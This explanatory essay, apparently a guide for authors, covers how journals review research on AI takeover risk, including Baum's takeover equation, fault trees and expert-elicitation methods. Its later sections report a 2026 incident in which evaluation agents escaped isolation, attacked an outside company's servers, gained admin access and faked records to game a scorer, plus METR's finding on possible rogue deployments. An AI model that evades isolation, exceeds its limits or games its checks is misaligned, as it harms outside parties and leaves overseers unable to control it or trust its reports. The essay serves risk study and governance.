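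Inclusivity concerns the people a model leaves out. Models built on averages can hide what happens to minorities, and a single probability of takeover doesn't show who would lose control first or who would bear the burden of prevention. The fourth principle is complexity without complicatedness. A complex model, in their sense, can produce behaviour that no part of it would show alone, while a complicated one merely has many parts. They cite a two-parameter flu model that outperformed Google Flu Trends, which had many more parameters and was withdrawn by Google in about 2015.

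Relevance over precision means preferring broad descriptions of possible futures, especially transformative ones, to exact figures. The last principle, contribution, means that the model should offer more than its forecast, such as a comparison of alternatives or a better explanation of how something happens.

Derbyshire and colleagues cite a 2020 manifesto in *Nature* by Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors as an inspiration. The manifesto covers models used in public life generally and warns modellers to mind their assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. Most of the *Futures* principles have a counterpart in it. Assumptions and unknowns come under transparency, framing and consequences under reflexivity, and hubris under the preference for simple models and modest precision. The main additions are inclusivity as a separate principle and the requirement to contribute to futures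 studies. An author who has followed the manifesto therefore already meets much of what the principles require, but still has to explain why the paper belongs in *Futures*.

The principles don't settle how to judge a forecast meant to change the future. Derbyshire and colleagues do not think accuracy is the right test, which is fair to a warning that people heeded but would also excuse one that was simply wrong. Forecasts of AI takeover are even harder to judge, because reaching 2040 without a takeover would be consistent with an estimate of 5% and with one of 0.01%. An author can give referees something firmer to assess by including claims that people can check sooner, such as how often a shutdown drill succeeds.

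### One abstract before two referees

Suppose both journals receive this invented abstract:

> We estimate the probability of AI takeover by 2040. Twelve experts estimated the probability of four steps: developers build an AI capable of takeover (50%), its goals differ from those they intended (50%), it escapes their control (50%) and it defeats every attempt to stop it (40%). Multiplying the average answers gives 5%. Governments should treat AI takeover as a serious risk.

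The *Risk Analysis* referee would object that the abstract never defines takeover or gives its consequences. The multiplication is also doubtful, because it only works if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the experts put the last step at 40% in general but at 60% for an AI that had already escaped, the answer would be 7.5% instead of 5%. The averages also hide disagreement, since an expert who chose 10% at every step would arrive at 0.01% and one who chose 80% would arrive at 41%. Finally, "treat as a serious risk" is too vague to act on.

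The author could go back to the experts, ask for intervals and report what each one rests on. In this invented revision, every row assumes the rows above it:

| Step | Interval | Basis | Strength of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build a capable AI by 2040 | 30–80% | Trends in test results, expert judgement | Moderate |
| Its goals differ from the intended ones | 20–70% | Experiments on existing systems | Weak |
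| It escapes control | 20–70% | Containment tests on less capable systems | Weak |
| It defeats attempts to stop it | 10–60% | Argument and exercises | Very weak |

Multiplying the low ends gives 0.12%, and multiplying the high ends gives 23.5%. This range may be enough for a decision, even though it is less precise than 5%. Suppose a government can require an emergency shutdown system, which would cut the last probability by a quarter, or training audits, which would cut the second by a tenth. The shutdown system would then cut the total risk by a quarter and the audits by a tenth, wherever the true probabilities fall within their intervals, so the ranking of the two policies doesn't depend on the 5% estimate.

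The size of the benefit remains very uncertain. The shutdown system would lower the probability of takeover by 0.03 percentage points at one end of the range and by nearly 6 at the other, so an expensive system might be worth buying only at the high end. The argument also now depends on the "quarter" and the "tenth", which the author has to defend. Drills and past audits can at least provide some evidence on those. The revised abstract might read:

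> We compare two safeguards against AI takeover by 2040, defined as AI control that no government can reverse within a year and that causes at least 10 million deaths. Experts estimate the probability at between 0.1% and 24%, and knowledge of the final step is very weak. Drills and past audits suggest that an emergency shutdown system would remove about a quarter of this risk and training audits about a tenth. The shutdown system reduces risk more at every probability in this range, but whether it justifies its cost depends on the probability.

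A *Futures* referee would have started somewhere else. The four steps leave out a gradual loss of control in which no AI ever escapes, because people hand over one decision after another. Twelve experts decided what counts as takeover, and nobody else had a say. The author hasn't considered what developers or officials would do on reading "5%". Adding thirty more steps would make the model more complicated without answering any of this. For *Futures*, the author would need new evidence, and the abstract might become:

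> Estimates of AI takeover can change the behaviour they describe. We showed a simple model of takeover to officials, AI developers and community groups near large data centres, and asked how each would respond. Some developers saw a high estimate as a reason to hurry, while officials saw it as a reason to require licences. Community groups raised a possibility the model left out, that people give up control gradually. We use the model to compare these responses, not to make a forecast.

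### Where the standards conflict and agree

*Risk Analysis* and *Futures* differ most sharply over numerical probabilities. In Aven's framework, an assessor may give a subjective probability to any event, as long as they show the knowledge behind it. Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that prediction should be a model's main purpose. A *Risk Analysis* referee is therefore likely to ask for more sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. A *Futures* referee may think this analysis distracts from what the model leaves out. Revising for one journal uses up words that the other would want for something else, so a paper that tries to satisfy both will probably be weaker for each.

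They also approach decisions differently. The Society's tests tie an analysis to specific decision-makers and their options, whereas Derbyshire and colleagues worry that choosing among known options keeps better ones from being considered. The two approaches still overlap, because Lathrop, Roed and colleagues also include a test for whether the analysts looked for new courses of action.

The two sides differ less on values than their vocabulary suggests. Derbyshire and colleagues consider it legitimate to build a study around avoiding extreme climate change, and they expect authors to be open about the future they prefer. A risk scientist might call that advocacy, but Aven's group asks analysts to disclose whether they are advising on a decision or defending one, and defending a proposed action is an acceptable goal under the Society's tests. An author who wants a moratorium on some kind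 of AI can therefore say so in either journal.

Both standards also require a paper to state its assumptions in plain language, pay attention to surprises and consider the views of the people affected. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Derbyshire is the first author of the *Futures* principles and also wrote the article on unknowledge with Aven. A referee at either journal who has never read these standards may care about other things. Still, undefined terms and unexplained numbers would hurt a paper under both standards, so they should be fixed first.

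### The journal's AI tools

Authors can get some of this criticism from software before they submit. Cox, Aven, Guikema and colleagues evaluated two experimental tools in *Can AI help authors prepare better risk science manuscripts?* (2025). The Screener checks fit by comparing a draft, or just an abstract, with the journal's published guidance. *Risk Analysis* has used it since January 2025. The Reviewer comments on a manuscript's methods and its interpretation of the results.

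Users generally found the Screener useful, but their ratings of the Reviewer ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. They were a convenience sample of some area editors, two authors with manuscripts in progress and four whose papers had been published. Seven of the eight people who wrote the evaluation are on the journal's staff list. With so few users, the ratings can't show how often the Reviewer's advice is right, or whether a paper that passes the Screener has better chances with an editor.

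Cox has also built a related assistant, described in *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning*, that helps authors check causal claims drawn from epidemiological data in health risk assessments. The catalogue record for the 2025 evaluation lists a grant from the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. Chemical companies have an interest in how strictly reviewers judge evidence of harm, so the grant is relevant to readers, although it doesn't show that either tool is biased. Under the Society's own quality tests, analysts should disclose all funding sources and amounts.

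Takeover papers are hard for the Screener to assess, because the guidance behind it concentrates on health, safety and the environment. It would probably mark down the first abstract above for having no practical application, which would be useful to know because an editor is likely to have the same complaint. A low rating for the revised version would be harder to interpret, as it might only reflect the unfamiliar subject. In a survey by Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, researchers who had compared AI and human reviews of their manuscripts overwhelmingly preferred AI as a check before submission to AI as a replacement for referees. The Screener is suitable as a check before submission, provided the author also shows the draft to a risk scientist who doesn't work on AI.

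## Modelling the risk of AI takeover

*Risk Analysis* has already published a peer-reviewed paper on AI takeover. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum 2024) examines whether the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT could take over the world and cause a catastrophe. Vicki Bier handled it as editor, two anonymous referees commented, and it appeared online in 2024 and in the April 2025 issue. Unlike the invented abstract above, the paper gives an equation for the risk but puts no numbers in it. Its evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, and AI progress has made some of it outdated, so anyone who cites the paper now has to separate its method from its findings.

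### The earlier fault tree

Baum had already modelled takeover with Anthony Barrett, a colleague at GCRI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe that begins with superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than humans in all respects. A computer science journal published the paper in 2017.

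A fault tree starts at the top with the failure engineers want to prevent and branches down into the events and conditions that could produce it, joined by logical gates. An AND gate requires everything beneath it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one thing to happen. Suppose a hospital loses power only if the mains and its generator both fail, and the generator fails if it has no fuel or won't start. If the probability is 10% that the mains fail, 2% that the generator has no fuel and 5% that it won't start, the generator fails with a probability of 6.9% and the hospital loses power with a probability of about 0.7%. This calculation treats the events as independent. The true probability would be higher if a flood could both cut the mains and soak the generator.

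In Barrett and Baum's tree, the top event is an AI that has repeatedly improved itself and uses its power over humanity to cause a global catastrophe. This requires six conditions: such an AI is possible, someone builds the "seed" AI that starts improving itself, containment fails, humans fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it. In the model, preventing any one of these conditions therefore prevents the catastrophe.

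Barrett and Baum labelled two gates further down "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which type was right. People could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or while it does. If either effort would be enough on its own, the goals end up unsafe only when both fail, but if both are needed, one failure makes the goals unsafe. If, for illustration, the efforts had a 30% and a 40% chance of failing, the probability of unsafe goals would be 12% in the first case and 58% in the second. Better estimates of those chances wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, which is about the structure of the model.

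Barrett and Baum also attached each intervention to the parts of the tree it would affect. For example, a review board might stop a risky project before anyone builds a seed AI. They did not assign probabilities to the events because they considered many of the values highly uncertain, but they thought the diagram could still show people what to monitor and where to intervene.

### Two scenarios and seven characteristics

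Barrett and Baum modelled an AI that nobody had built yet, but by 2024 Baum could examine real systems. He listed the capabilities an AI might need for a takeover, looked up what language models could do, and compared the two.

He starts with two scenarios, which he presents as illustrations, not predictions. In the first, a single AI takes over quickly. An advanced language model, whose goal is to pick the text that best fits what came before, might seize the world's resources to do this better and kill everyone as a side effect. In the second, many AI systems take over gradually. Companies let language models run more and more of the economy until nobody can remove them without causing great suffering. Humans then lose oversight and, eventually, the resources they need to live.

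Baum's fast scenario has a single AI and the slow one has many, but many copies of an AI could also act together within days. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the number of agents as a separate dimension, which makes such gaps easier to spot, although its own model of sudden loss of control also has a single agent. An author who uses Baum's scenarios should add a fast one with many agents, because an incident in 2026 came closer to that than to either of the others.

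Baum then lists seven characteristics, C1 to C7. The first six are capabilities taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Intelligence amplification (C1) is an AI's ability to increase its own cognitive powers, perhaps by running on more computers or rewriting its code. Strategizing (C2) is the ability to plan towards distant goals against intelligent opponents. Social manipulation (C3) is the ability to get people to help the AI, knowingly or not, and hacking (C4) is the ability to exploit flaws in computer systems. Technology research (C5) covers inventing things that help the AI defeat humans, such as weapons. Economic productivity (C6) covers earning money and making human workers unnecessary.

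C7 is dangerous goals, meaning goals that would lead the AI both to take over and to cause a catastrophe. Baum warns that the seven may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Other researchers' lists mostly fit within his. Planning (C2) and manipulation (C3) recur in them, so he suggests that these two may matter most.

### The equation

Baum combines the characteristics in what he calls a highly simplified model:

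> R = PT(C1…C6) × PK(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a particular AI system or group of systems. PT is the probability that they are able to take over, and PK is the probability of a catastrophe given that they are able to. The two factors correspond roughly to the two halves of the fault tree. (Baum's manuscript at one point calls PT a function of C7, evidently a slip for PK.)

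The words "given that they are able to" are essential for the same reason that each step in the invented abstract had to assume the steps before it. Suppose 10 of 100 possible AI systems could take over. Eight of those 10 have dangerous goals, and so do 18 of the other 90. The risk is then 10% × 80%, or 8%. An analyst who used the share of all systems with dangerous goals, 26%, would get 2.6% and understate the risk by a factor of three, because the two conditions tend to occur together, as with the flood and the generator.

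Baum gives a reason to expect this. A language model that only recognises patterns in text may have no notion of an outside world with resources to seize, but such a model probably couldn't take over either. One that understands the world might be capable of takeover and have a reason to attempt it.

The equation has two other gaps that an author should fill. It has no time period, so R could refer to one year or to the whole life of a system. It also describes only the AI, although the same AI would have a lower PT against well-defended computers than against poorly defended ones.

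Even without good data, the equation can show which input contributes most to the uncertainty in R. Suppose, for illustration, that PT lies between 0.001 and 0.1, and PK between 0.1 and 0.9. R then lies between 0.0001 and 0.09, a 900-fold range. Most of that range comes from PT, which varies 100-fold, while PK varies ninefold. Research that precisely estimated PT would therefore narrow the range far more than research that did the same for PK.

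Now suppose a regulator would impose costly controls if R was at least 0.01. If tests put PT at 0.001, R could be no higher than 0.0009, and the regulator could postpone the controls without knowing more about the AI's goals. If tests put PT at 0.1, R would be at least 0.01, and the controls would be justified whatever the AI's goals. PK would affect the decision only at intermediate values of PT, such as 0.03, where R runs from 0.003 to 0.027. On these inputs, the regulator should pay for tests of capability first.

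### Why Baum gave no numbers

Baum left the equation empty for several reasons. Nobody knows how the six capabilities combine into PT. An analyst can't simply score each one and multiply, because the capabilities interact. For example, an AI could trick an employee in order to hack a computer, or spend its profits on research. Developers keep some facts about their models secret, and even they don't fully understand how the models work inside. Experts also disagree about whether deep learning, the technique behind language models, can produce every kind of intelligence. Baum doubts that anyone has real expertise in the probability of takeover, which would limit the value of pooling expert estimates.

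Baum is just as cautious about the future. A graph in the paper shows risk rising with the size of language models and then levelling off. He drew the curve by hand so that readers would not mistake it for data.

Baum concludes that PT was low, "perhaps very low", for existing models. Under the risk-science standard, he could have given an interval and explained how weak the evidence for it was. "Low" could mean one in 100 or one in 100,000, and a government would respond very differently to those. One reason to leave the number out is that people would quote it without its basis, but they can do the same with a word. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) cites Baum's 2024 paper in a footnote for the view that the current level of risk is low, without giving the evidence behind it. An interval with its basis stated next to it would probably have been more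 useful.

Baum's advice on governance follows from the low PT. He considers a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for a worldwide ban on new language models, backed if necessary by airstrikes on data centres. Such a ban could increase the risk of nuclear war. Suppose it removed the whole takeover risk but added 0.001 to the probability of an equally bad nuclear war. The ban would then be worth having if R were 0.09, but not if R were 0.0001. Baum thinks existing models don't justify anything so extreme. He prefers measures that also help with other AI problems, along with monitoring for warning signs, chiefly increases in C1 to C6. If those signs appeared, governments could consider stronger steps, such as halting development until people had dealt with the danger.

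### The evidence in late 2026

The evidence behind the low PT was reasonable at the time. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words reversed, a small test of planning. Language models helped human hackers but didn't hack on their own behalf. They could write practice problems that improved their coding, but the main advances in AI still came from companies' spending on hardware and software.

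The hardest test of these findings came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through an evaluation of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later sent two staff and a researcher from another safety group to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

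Baum's finding on hacking is therefore out of date. He was concerned about an AI that hacks autonomously in pursuit of its own goals, for example to escape constraints or take over computing resources. The July agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. However, the evaluation had asked them to hack something, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

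The finding on planning is nearly as outdated. One agent acted as coordinator, divided the work into several approaches and sent out hundreds of assignments, which the other agents often delegated in turn. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. But the agents spent days, and much of their effort, trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours. They did poorly on awareness of the strategic environment, which is part of Baum's C2.

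The result for AI-led research is mixed. In 2024 Baum saw language models as tools for human scientists. In July 2026 agents designed experiments, shared the results and built tools on one another's work for days without human direction, but all for the narrow purpose of cheating on a test. We also can't tell from the incident whether AI systems now lead the development of better AI, which Baum said would be a much bigger concern. To update C1, an author would need to know how much of AI companies' own research their models now do.

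| Characteristic | What Baum reported in 2024 | What METR found about July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 Intelligence amplification | Self-improvement in narrow areas such as coding | Outside the investigation |
| C2 Strategizing | Failure at simple planning tasks | Large coordinated projects, built on a wrong belief about scoring |
| C3 Social manipulation | A model lied to a worker who asked if it was a robot | Agents pressed other agents to sacrifice their own tasks |
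| C4 Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company |
| C5 Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Agents invented and shared methods of cheating |
| C6 Economic productivity | Help for workers, but losses for developers | Outside the investigation |
| C7 Dangerous goals | Unclear whether models have goals about the world | Agents broke limits they recognised, to cheat on a test and help other agents |

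The incident resembles Baum's fast scenario in one respect. An ordinary goal, passing a test, grew into an attack on another company's servers. The agents were also inclined to help one another, and some risked their own scores to do so. When OpenAI first reported the break-in, the agents seemed to be trying to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Their faked records were also meant for the scorer, not for people, so the report shows no sign of a plan to seize power from humans.

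METR's evidence also has limits. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI models. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes their warning that one of those models may have lied in its analysis. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

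There had already been signs of trouble. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected this to change within months.

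METR organises that assessment under means, motive and opportunity. Motive corresponds roughly to PK in Baum's equation, while PT combines means with opportunity, the chance that an attempt succeeds despite the safeguards. Separating means from opportunity improves on Baum's equation, because a company can strengthen its safeguards long before anyone knows how to make a model worse at hacking but equally useful.

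### Have the warning signs appeared?

By Baum's criteria, at least two signs have appeared. AI hacking has clearly passed the point he described, and AI strategizing has improved a great deal. A third sign, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is an AI's attempt to acquire power. This fits the July agents, which obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, even if they did so for a test.

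A paper that people cite for its low estimate therefore now supports stronger governance. It doesn't support any particular measure, because Baum wrote that "significant change" in the signs could justify more aggressive steps but never set a threshold, so readers could disagree about what is significant. A better version would name events in advance, such as an agent breaking into an outside organisation without instructions, and specify a response to each.

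The events of July also weaken one of Baum's assumptions. He thought existing models were unlikely to have unnoticed capabilities, given how much attention they received. The agents opened their message board on 8 July. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI discovered the attack only after an alarm on 19 July, when other agents had broken into one of its own computing clusters. Baum relied on published sources, which could not have shown what an internal model was doing at the time. Anyone who repeats his comparison needs access like METR's, or should say that the estimate covers only public information.

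None of this means that takeover is close. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). Her judgement is striking because she had studied the transcripts, but it isn't a probability, and the rest of the way may be harder. The agents failed to find a general way to fool the scorer, and most of them stopped at once on 12 July for reasons nobody has established.

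An author could include the new evidence in the equation by raising the lower bound of PT. If the July 2026 evidence ruled out PT values below 0.01, and the other invented inputs stayed the same, R would lie between 0.001 and 0.09. The range would shrink from 900-fold to 90-fold, only because the lowest risk values had been excluded. Baum's comparison and conditional equation still work in this example, but his finding that existing models fall well short should be reported with its date.

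### Withholding hazardous detail

A careful account of what an AI needs for a takeover could help someone build an AI capable of it. Baum acknowledges this and says he limited the detail on dangerous designs, mostly to summaries of earlier work. He judged that what remained was more useful for governance than for building such a system, and that the subject was already in the headlines. He also argues that nobody should list the necessary characteristics in much detail.

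Withholding details conflicts with what referees usually want. They can't check a function for PT that the author has deliberately left vague, and a reader can't tell whether the missing part is dangerous or merely weak. Withholding also gives a careless author an excuse for vagueness. Baum is uncertain enough about PT that it probably did his paper little harm, but it would do much more harm to a model with precise inputs.

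Authors can reduce the problem by describing a capability through its result. "The agent gained administrator access in four of 20 trials" is enough for a risk estimate, so the paper can omit the method of entry. Authors can also state whether redactions affected their conclusions, as METR does at the start of both its 2026 reports. In the July investigation, METR also marks passages it had to paraphrase. Its redactions mostly protected company information, but a similar note would work for hazardous detail. An author could also ask the editor whether a referee may see the full version in confidence.

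### What else the journal accepted

Baum's paper is part of a two-part special issue on AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, the editorial by Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues for the first part, describes 14 papers, of which only Baum's concerns takeover. Several others use AI as a tool, for example to predict maritime accidents from near misses or to plan rescue routes in floods. One tested whether ChatGPT could assess the risks of consumer products, and safety experts found its advice inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic.

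Most of the papers on the dangers of AI deal with a system or sector that the authors could examine. One team analysed what could go wrong with ten robots that store and return people's belongings in a cloakroom, and one researcher interviewed 40 professionals about AI in healthcare. Apart from Baum's work, the paper that comes closest to addressing a global catastrophe simulates how AI-driven cyberattacks could spread through world trade.

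*Second Volume of the Special Issue* (Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second part in March 2026. That month's contents list has 16 articles and a book review, none about takeover. The list doesn't mark which articles belong to the special issue, but at least three are about AI. In one, researchers trained a language model to find causes and effects in reports of failures at American nuclear plants. In another, they asked 396 patients which risks of medical AI mattered most to them, and data quality came just ahead of privacy. In the third, they assessed AI in carbon trading using attack trees, which are similar to fault trees but have an attacker's goal at the top. Unlike Barrett and Baum, they estimated likelihoods and impacts, which is easier to do for data theft from a trading platform than for the loss of human control.

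*Risk Analysis* has also published work on catastrophic AI risks other than takeover. In *Toward risk analysis of the impact of artificial intelligence on the deliberate biological threat landscape*, Walsh (2025) asks how to assess whether AI makes a biological attack more likely or more harmful. A 2023 US executive order had called for such an assessment, so the paper had a user from the start. Walsh presents one quantitative and one qualitative framework and tries both on "notional", or made-up, scenarios. A *Risk Analysis* author can therefore demonstrate a method with invented inputs, provided the paper says so. Invented scenarios also keep real attack plans out of print, though that may not be why Walsh used them.

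In the same December 2025 issue, Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues model a developer's decision about when to release an AI system. Waiting gives the developer time to find faults but may let a competitor sell first. They don't discuss takeover, but the same trade-off affects any company deciding how long to test a dangerous model.

The journal also accepted a paper with no model of catastrophe, in which Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that the companies building the most advanced AI need an internal audit team. In the "Three Lines" model, which most listed companies use, the first line makes the product and manages its risks, and the second advises and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board of directors instead of to the executives. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief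 risk officer's reports on how large a risk is.

Schuett applies this to problems specific to AI. The people who build a model often also test it, and have an incentive to play down bad results. Auditors could sit in on their discussions and question their conclusions. They could also hire outsiders to attack the company's security, check whether the company keeps its promises to pause development, and give worried employees someone to talk to. An audit team might have asked before July 2026 whether OpenAI's alarms would detect a thousand agents communicating with each other. Schuett accepts that audits slow a company down, that executives can gain influence over the auditors, and that auditors may lack the skill to spot bad practices.

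The argument for internal audit suits *Risk Analysis* because it shows where a practice with a long record elsewhere would help. Readers can judge it without knowing PT or PK, so new models haven't made it obsolete. However, the claim that developers seemed to have no internal audit teams rests on public information from before 2025 and needs checking. The argument's main weakness is that the evidence comes from ordinary companies, where internal audit has improved fraud prevention and internal controls, and not from anything like AI development. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses the practical questions that Schuett left open, including how much technical information auditors should see, whether to hire them from outside, and how often they should report.

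## Estimating probabilities and dates from expert judgement

Baum put no numbers into his takeover equation, partly because he doubted that anyone has real expertise in the probability of takeover. Other authors have still used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing probabilities or dates from specialists when data are lacking. Research on AI catastrophe depends on it more than most research does. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources that estimated the likelihood of such hazards. Of these, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

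### Running an elicitation

The first step is to define the event so that two strangers could later agree on whether it had happened. Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimates. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers that asked one question about human-level machine intelligence and another about AI outperforming humans at all jobs. The survey's designers meant them to be logically equivalent, but the median answer was 45 years for the first and 120 years for the second.

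Next, the author decides who counts as an expert, preferably before inviting anyone. A study of AI takeover needs several kinds of expert. An AI developer may know how fast the technology is improving, but someone who runs a power grid probably knows more about whether people could shut an AI system down. The paper should report how many people the author invited and how many answered, because those who agree to discuss a catastrophe may be those who already worry about it.

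The experts then need training, since knowing a subject doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities. An author could ask each expert 20 factual questions and have them answer with ranges they are 90% sure are right. About 18 of the ranges should contain the correct answer. An expert who gets only 12 is overconfident and can practise giving wider ranges before the real questions begin. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts, but few researchers who estimate existential risks mention any training.

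To estimate a date, researchers usually ask experts for the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event. To estimate a probability, researchers can ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that experts don't simply build the range around their guess. Experts should give reasons for each answer.

Some experts will refuse to give a number. When David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, several disputed that this could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't, then had them describe the properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health measures would always be enough. Beard and colleagues use this example to show how an interviewer can get information that a questionnaire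 would miss. An interviewer who pushes this hard can also talk people into a higher estimate, so a paper using this method should report answers from before and after the discussion.

Experts can also learn from one another. In a Delphi study, a facilitator collects the experts' answers, sends everyone an anonymous summary with the reasons, and lets them revise over two or more rounds. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them. The method usually aims for consensus, which can pressure a lone dissenter who is right. The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts argue directly and then submit a final estimate anonymously, without having to agree.

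### Pooling the answers

Suppose three experts put the probability of AI takeover by 2040 at 0.1%, 2% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 10.7%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The three odds are about 0.0010, 0.0204 and 0.4286. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, or 0.0206, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.0%.

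A government that would require AI developers to be licensed if the risk was above 5% would do so under the first rule but not the second, even though the experts' answers were the same.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts understands the situation correctly and nobody can tell which. There is then a one-in-three chance that the true answer is 30%, and that possibility contributes 10 of the 10.7 percentage points. The low answers hardly affect the mean. If the first expert had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it would still be 10.7%, but if the third had said 60%, it would be 20.7%.

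The geometric mean of the odds fits a different assumption, that all three experts judge the same evidence with some error and each is as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low. Low answers then count as much as high ones. Changing the first answer to 0.001% would cut the result from 2.0% to 0.4%, and changing it to zero would make the result zero whatever the others said. Probably no one can tell a 0.1% chance of takeover from a 0.001% chance, yet this rule can give that difference a lot of weight.

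The odds rule does handle new evidence more consistently. If a discovery doubles each expert's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, so pooling before or after the discovery gives the same result. With the arithmetic mean, pooling first and then doubling the odds gives 19.3%, while doubling each expert's odds first gives 16.8%.

Neither rule is correct for every case, and the choice affects real estimates. In an Effective Altruism Forum reply collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a forecaster agreed that using a geometric mean for an earlier set of estimates would slightly lower his own probability of nuclear war.

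The median, 2% in the example, is harder to distort with one extreme answer. But as Beard and colleagues point out, multiplying the medians for successive steps can give a misleading result. Suppose three experts give superintelligence a probability of 90%, 50% and 10%, and give extinction, if superintelligence arrives, 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. An author should therefore multiply each expert's answers before pooling the results.

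A paper should name its pooling rule, explain why it was chosen and print every raw answer, anonymously if the experts prefer. Readers can then apply a different rule and see whether a pooled estimate of 2% came from experts who all said about 2% or from experts whose answers differed by a factor of 300.

### The surveys in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*

In *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel adapted a questionnaire that climate scientists had used to collect judgements about airborne particles. They gave it to 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's. The experts estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science,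 and exceeding human intelligence.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine article by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), reports a survey in which the experts' median answers gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The experts disagreed on the order of the milestones, except that superhuman AI would not come before the others. They disagreed just as much about danger. Four experts put the probability of a bad outcome for humanity above 60% whether an open-source project, the American military or a private company built the first AI to pass the test.

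The sample is the survey's main weakness. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, points out on its *AGI-09 Survey* page that people who attend a conference on AGI probably became interested in it because they thought it was achievable. At a 2006 conference, 41% of the academic AI researchers polled, most of them from outside AGI, said computers would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The Turing test was also ambiguous. Some participants asked which version counted, and the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation instead of five minutes.

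Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee had a larger and more varied sample. In the summer of 2018 they approached random attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and one on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, then dropped seven from people in jobs such as sales and journalism. They avoided terms like AGI and asked when AI could do a given share of "human tasks" at least as well as a typical human. They defined human tasks as all the tasks people are currently paid to do.

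The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The table gives their other forecasts as calendar years, counting from 2018. It also includes two later surveys of machine-learning authors from AI Impacts' list, with 461 and 1,714 respondents.

| Survey | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
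| 2009, 21 experts | AI passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2018, 164 responses | AI systems together can do 50% of human tasks | 2023 | 2028 | 2046 |
| 2018 | AI systems together can do 90% | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 2018 | AI systems together can do 99% | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 2018 | One broadly capable system can do 99% | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |
| 2022, 461 responses | Human-level AI | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
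| 2023, 1,714 responses | Human-level AI | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

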